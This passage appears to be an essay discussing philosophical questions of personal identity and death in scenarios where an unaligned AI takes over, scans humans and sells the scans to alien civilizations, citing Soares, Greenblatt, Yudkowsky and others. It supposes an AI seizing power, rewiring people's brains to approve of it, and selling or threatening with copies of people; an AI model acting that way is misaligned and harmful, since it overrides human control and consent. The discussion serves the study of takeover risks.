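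David Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers a similar question in their 2020 survey, which also covered Newcomb's problem. About 27 percent thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person would survive if a digital emulation replaced her brain, while 54 percent thought she would die. About 44 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity, which suggests that some philosophers accept that view but do not think a computer could carry on a person's psychology.

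A damaged record makes the question harder. Parfit called two people strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, as an ordinary person keeps from one day to the next. A scan would meet this threshold if it preserved two thirds of these connections, but not if it preserved only a third. The buyer could fill the gaps with plausible inventions, but the more it invented, the less reason the woman would have had to look forward to waking.

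A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* thought that people could come back without any record. Someone who wanted to revive a particular person could generate a random file from quantum events and run it as a mind. The file would almost certainly be wrong, but people in other branches would be doing the same for others who had died, so each person would reappear somewhere. If survival requires only a matching pattern, an archive adds nothing to this. On Parfit's view an archive would still matter, because he required the later person's memories to have some cause in the earlier person's life. A scan provides that causal link, which a random file lacks because it matches her only by luck.

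### What counts as death

Soares and Greenblatt define death in ways that don't depend on settling this dispute. Soares goes by what happens to people's bodies, so he counts even a later revival by aliens as an afterlife. He concedes that it would be easier to argue that people won't really die if someone with their genes and childhood, whose life split off from theirs years ago, wakes up in a rescue simulation. But he doesn't think that would honestly describe what had happened to them.

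Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person would still object to it on reflection. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one possible reason to object is that she strongly dislikes what happens to her after the upload.

This last condition has an odd consequence. Suppose an AI scans two sisters on the same day and sells the scans to different aliens. One sister gets a pleasant virtual life, while the other spends hers in experiments. For Soares, the AI killed both sisters, but on Greenblatt's definition it may have killed the second and not the first, even though it did the same thing to both.

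The definitions also differ in when they can be applied. Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if everyone in this universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover. Greenblatt also regards an upload that nobody ever resumes as effectively dead. A scan kept for a buyer who will arrive in 50 million years would be hard to classify at the 300-year mark, because nobody could know whether someone would resume it. Soares could say at once that everyone had died.

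Greenblatt's definition handles altered copies better. He counts a person as dead if an AI changes her, without her informed consent, into someone with wildly different preferences, or in a way she would consider as bad as death. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. The altered people would say they were happy, but their approval would not count because the AI had put it there.

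Habryka doubted that "dying" means much once an AI can remake brains from scratch. He still thought it more accurate to tell people that everyone they know will die than that the AI will leave them alone. He expected the AI to take apart and remake everything they knew, whatever trades it had made with people elsewhere.

### What the buyers would do

Soares expects alien buyers to do strange things with people because he thinks there would be a great many bidders, few of them friendly to humanity. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* took Yudkowsky's argument to imply perhaps a 5 percent chance that aliens would be nice. On this argument, human kindness depended on many accidents of history, so another species could easily lack it.

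Matolcsi was more hopeful. He thought that if humans decided to rescue others when they succeeded, their decision would be evidence that other successful civilizations would do the same, and so would be partly responsible for saving humanity. Soares compared humanity to a child who sees a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. The child may reason a little like the fireman, but he deserves almost no credit for the rescue.

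Some aliens might buy humans because they believed that humans would have done the same for them. But Soares noticed that people who talk about rescuing doomed aliens seldom make their help conditional on whether the aliens would have returned the favour. They say they would buy the aliens, give them nice things and teach them about friendship. To Soares, this looks like an impulse that some humans happen to have.

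His observation is a good reason to doubt that most buyers would be honouring an agreement. It is a weaker reason to expect them to be unkind, since the impulse he describes is generous and at least one evolved species has it. The lack of an agreement matters more for what happens after the sale. A buyer who owes humans a favour has a reason to ask what they would have wanted, but one acting on its own feelings may give them what it likes to see.

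*Cosmopolitan values don't come free* illustrates the difference with cows. Someone who only enjoys how cows look could replace them with better-looking objects, while someone who cares about the cows themselves tries to find out what they want and give it to them. An alien with the first attitude might edit its humans to be tamer or more amusing. Soares raises this possibility when he describes buyers who have their own ends and might leave people "twisted according to how they prefer creatures to be".

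Because scans are easy to copy, selling them to a kind buyer would not necessarily keep them from a cruel one. Suppose the AI sells the archive to 20 civilizations, each with an independent 5 percent chance of reviving people well and a 1 percent chance of mistreating them. The chance that at least one revives people well is 64 percent, and the chance that at least one mistreats them is 18 percent. With 100 buyers, these chances rise to 99 percent and 63 percent.

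The number of copies each buyer runs matters too. If nine buyers each run one contented copy of a woman and a tenth runs 1,000 copies of her in painful experiments, about 99 percent of her copies are in the experiments. The tenth buyer might do this without hating her, because it wants to know how humans respond to pain and finds it easier to run the scans than to work out the answer.

A seller or buyer could also use the archive to make the kind of threat that Greenblatt mentions. He thinks such threats are unlikely but expects the result to be worse than death. Whoever made the threat would not need living captives and could run as many copies as it liked. The civilizations most vulnerable to such threats would be those that cared about humans, including the ones most likely to pay for a good revival.

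A kind civilization could try to buy every copy and have the AI erase its own. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a jointly built superintelligence that enforces deals, and it could verify the erasure. But an AI that knew what the buyer feared could demand more for the erasure, and neither side could get back copies that the AI had already sold.

Whether a person should want to be in the archive therefore depends on how bad the worst outcomes are and how likely they are. Suppose a woman regards a good revival as a gain of 1, never waking as 0 and a life of suffering as a loss of 10. She should want the AI to scan her only if a good revival is more than ten times as likely as a bad one. If the AI kept only her genome and a few letters, a buyer could still grow a twin or build an imitation and mistreat it, but the buyer would not have her memories.
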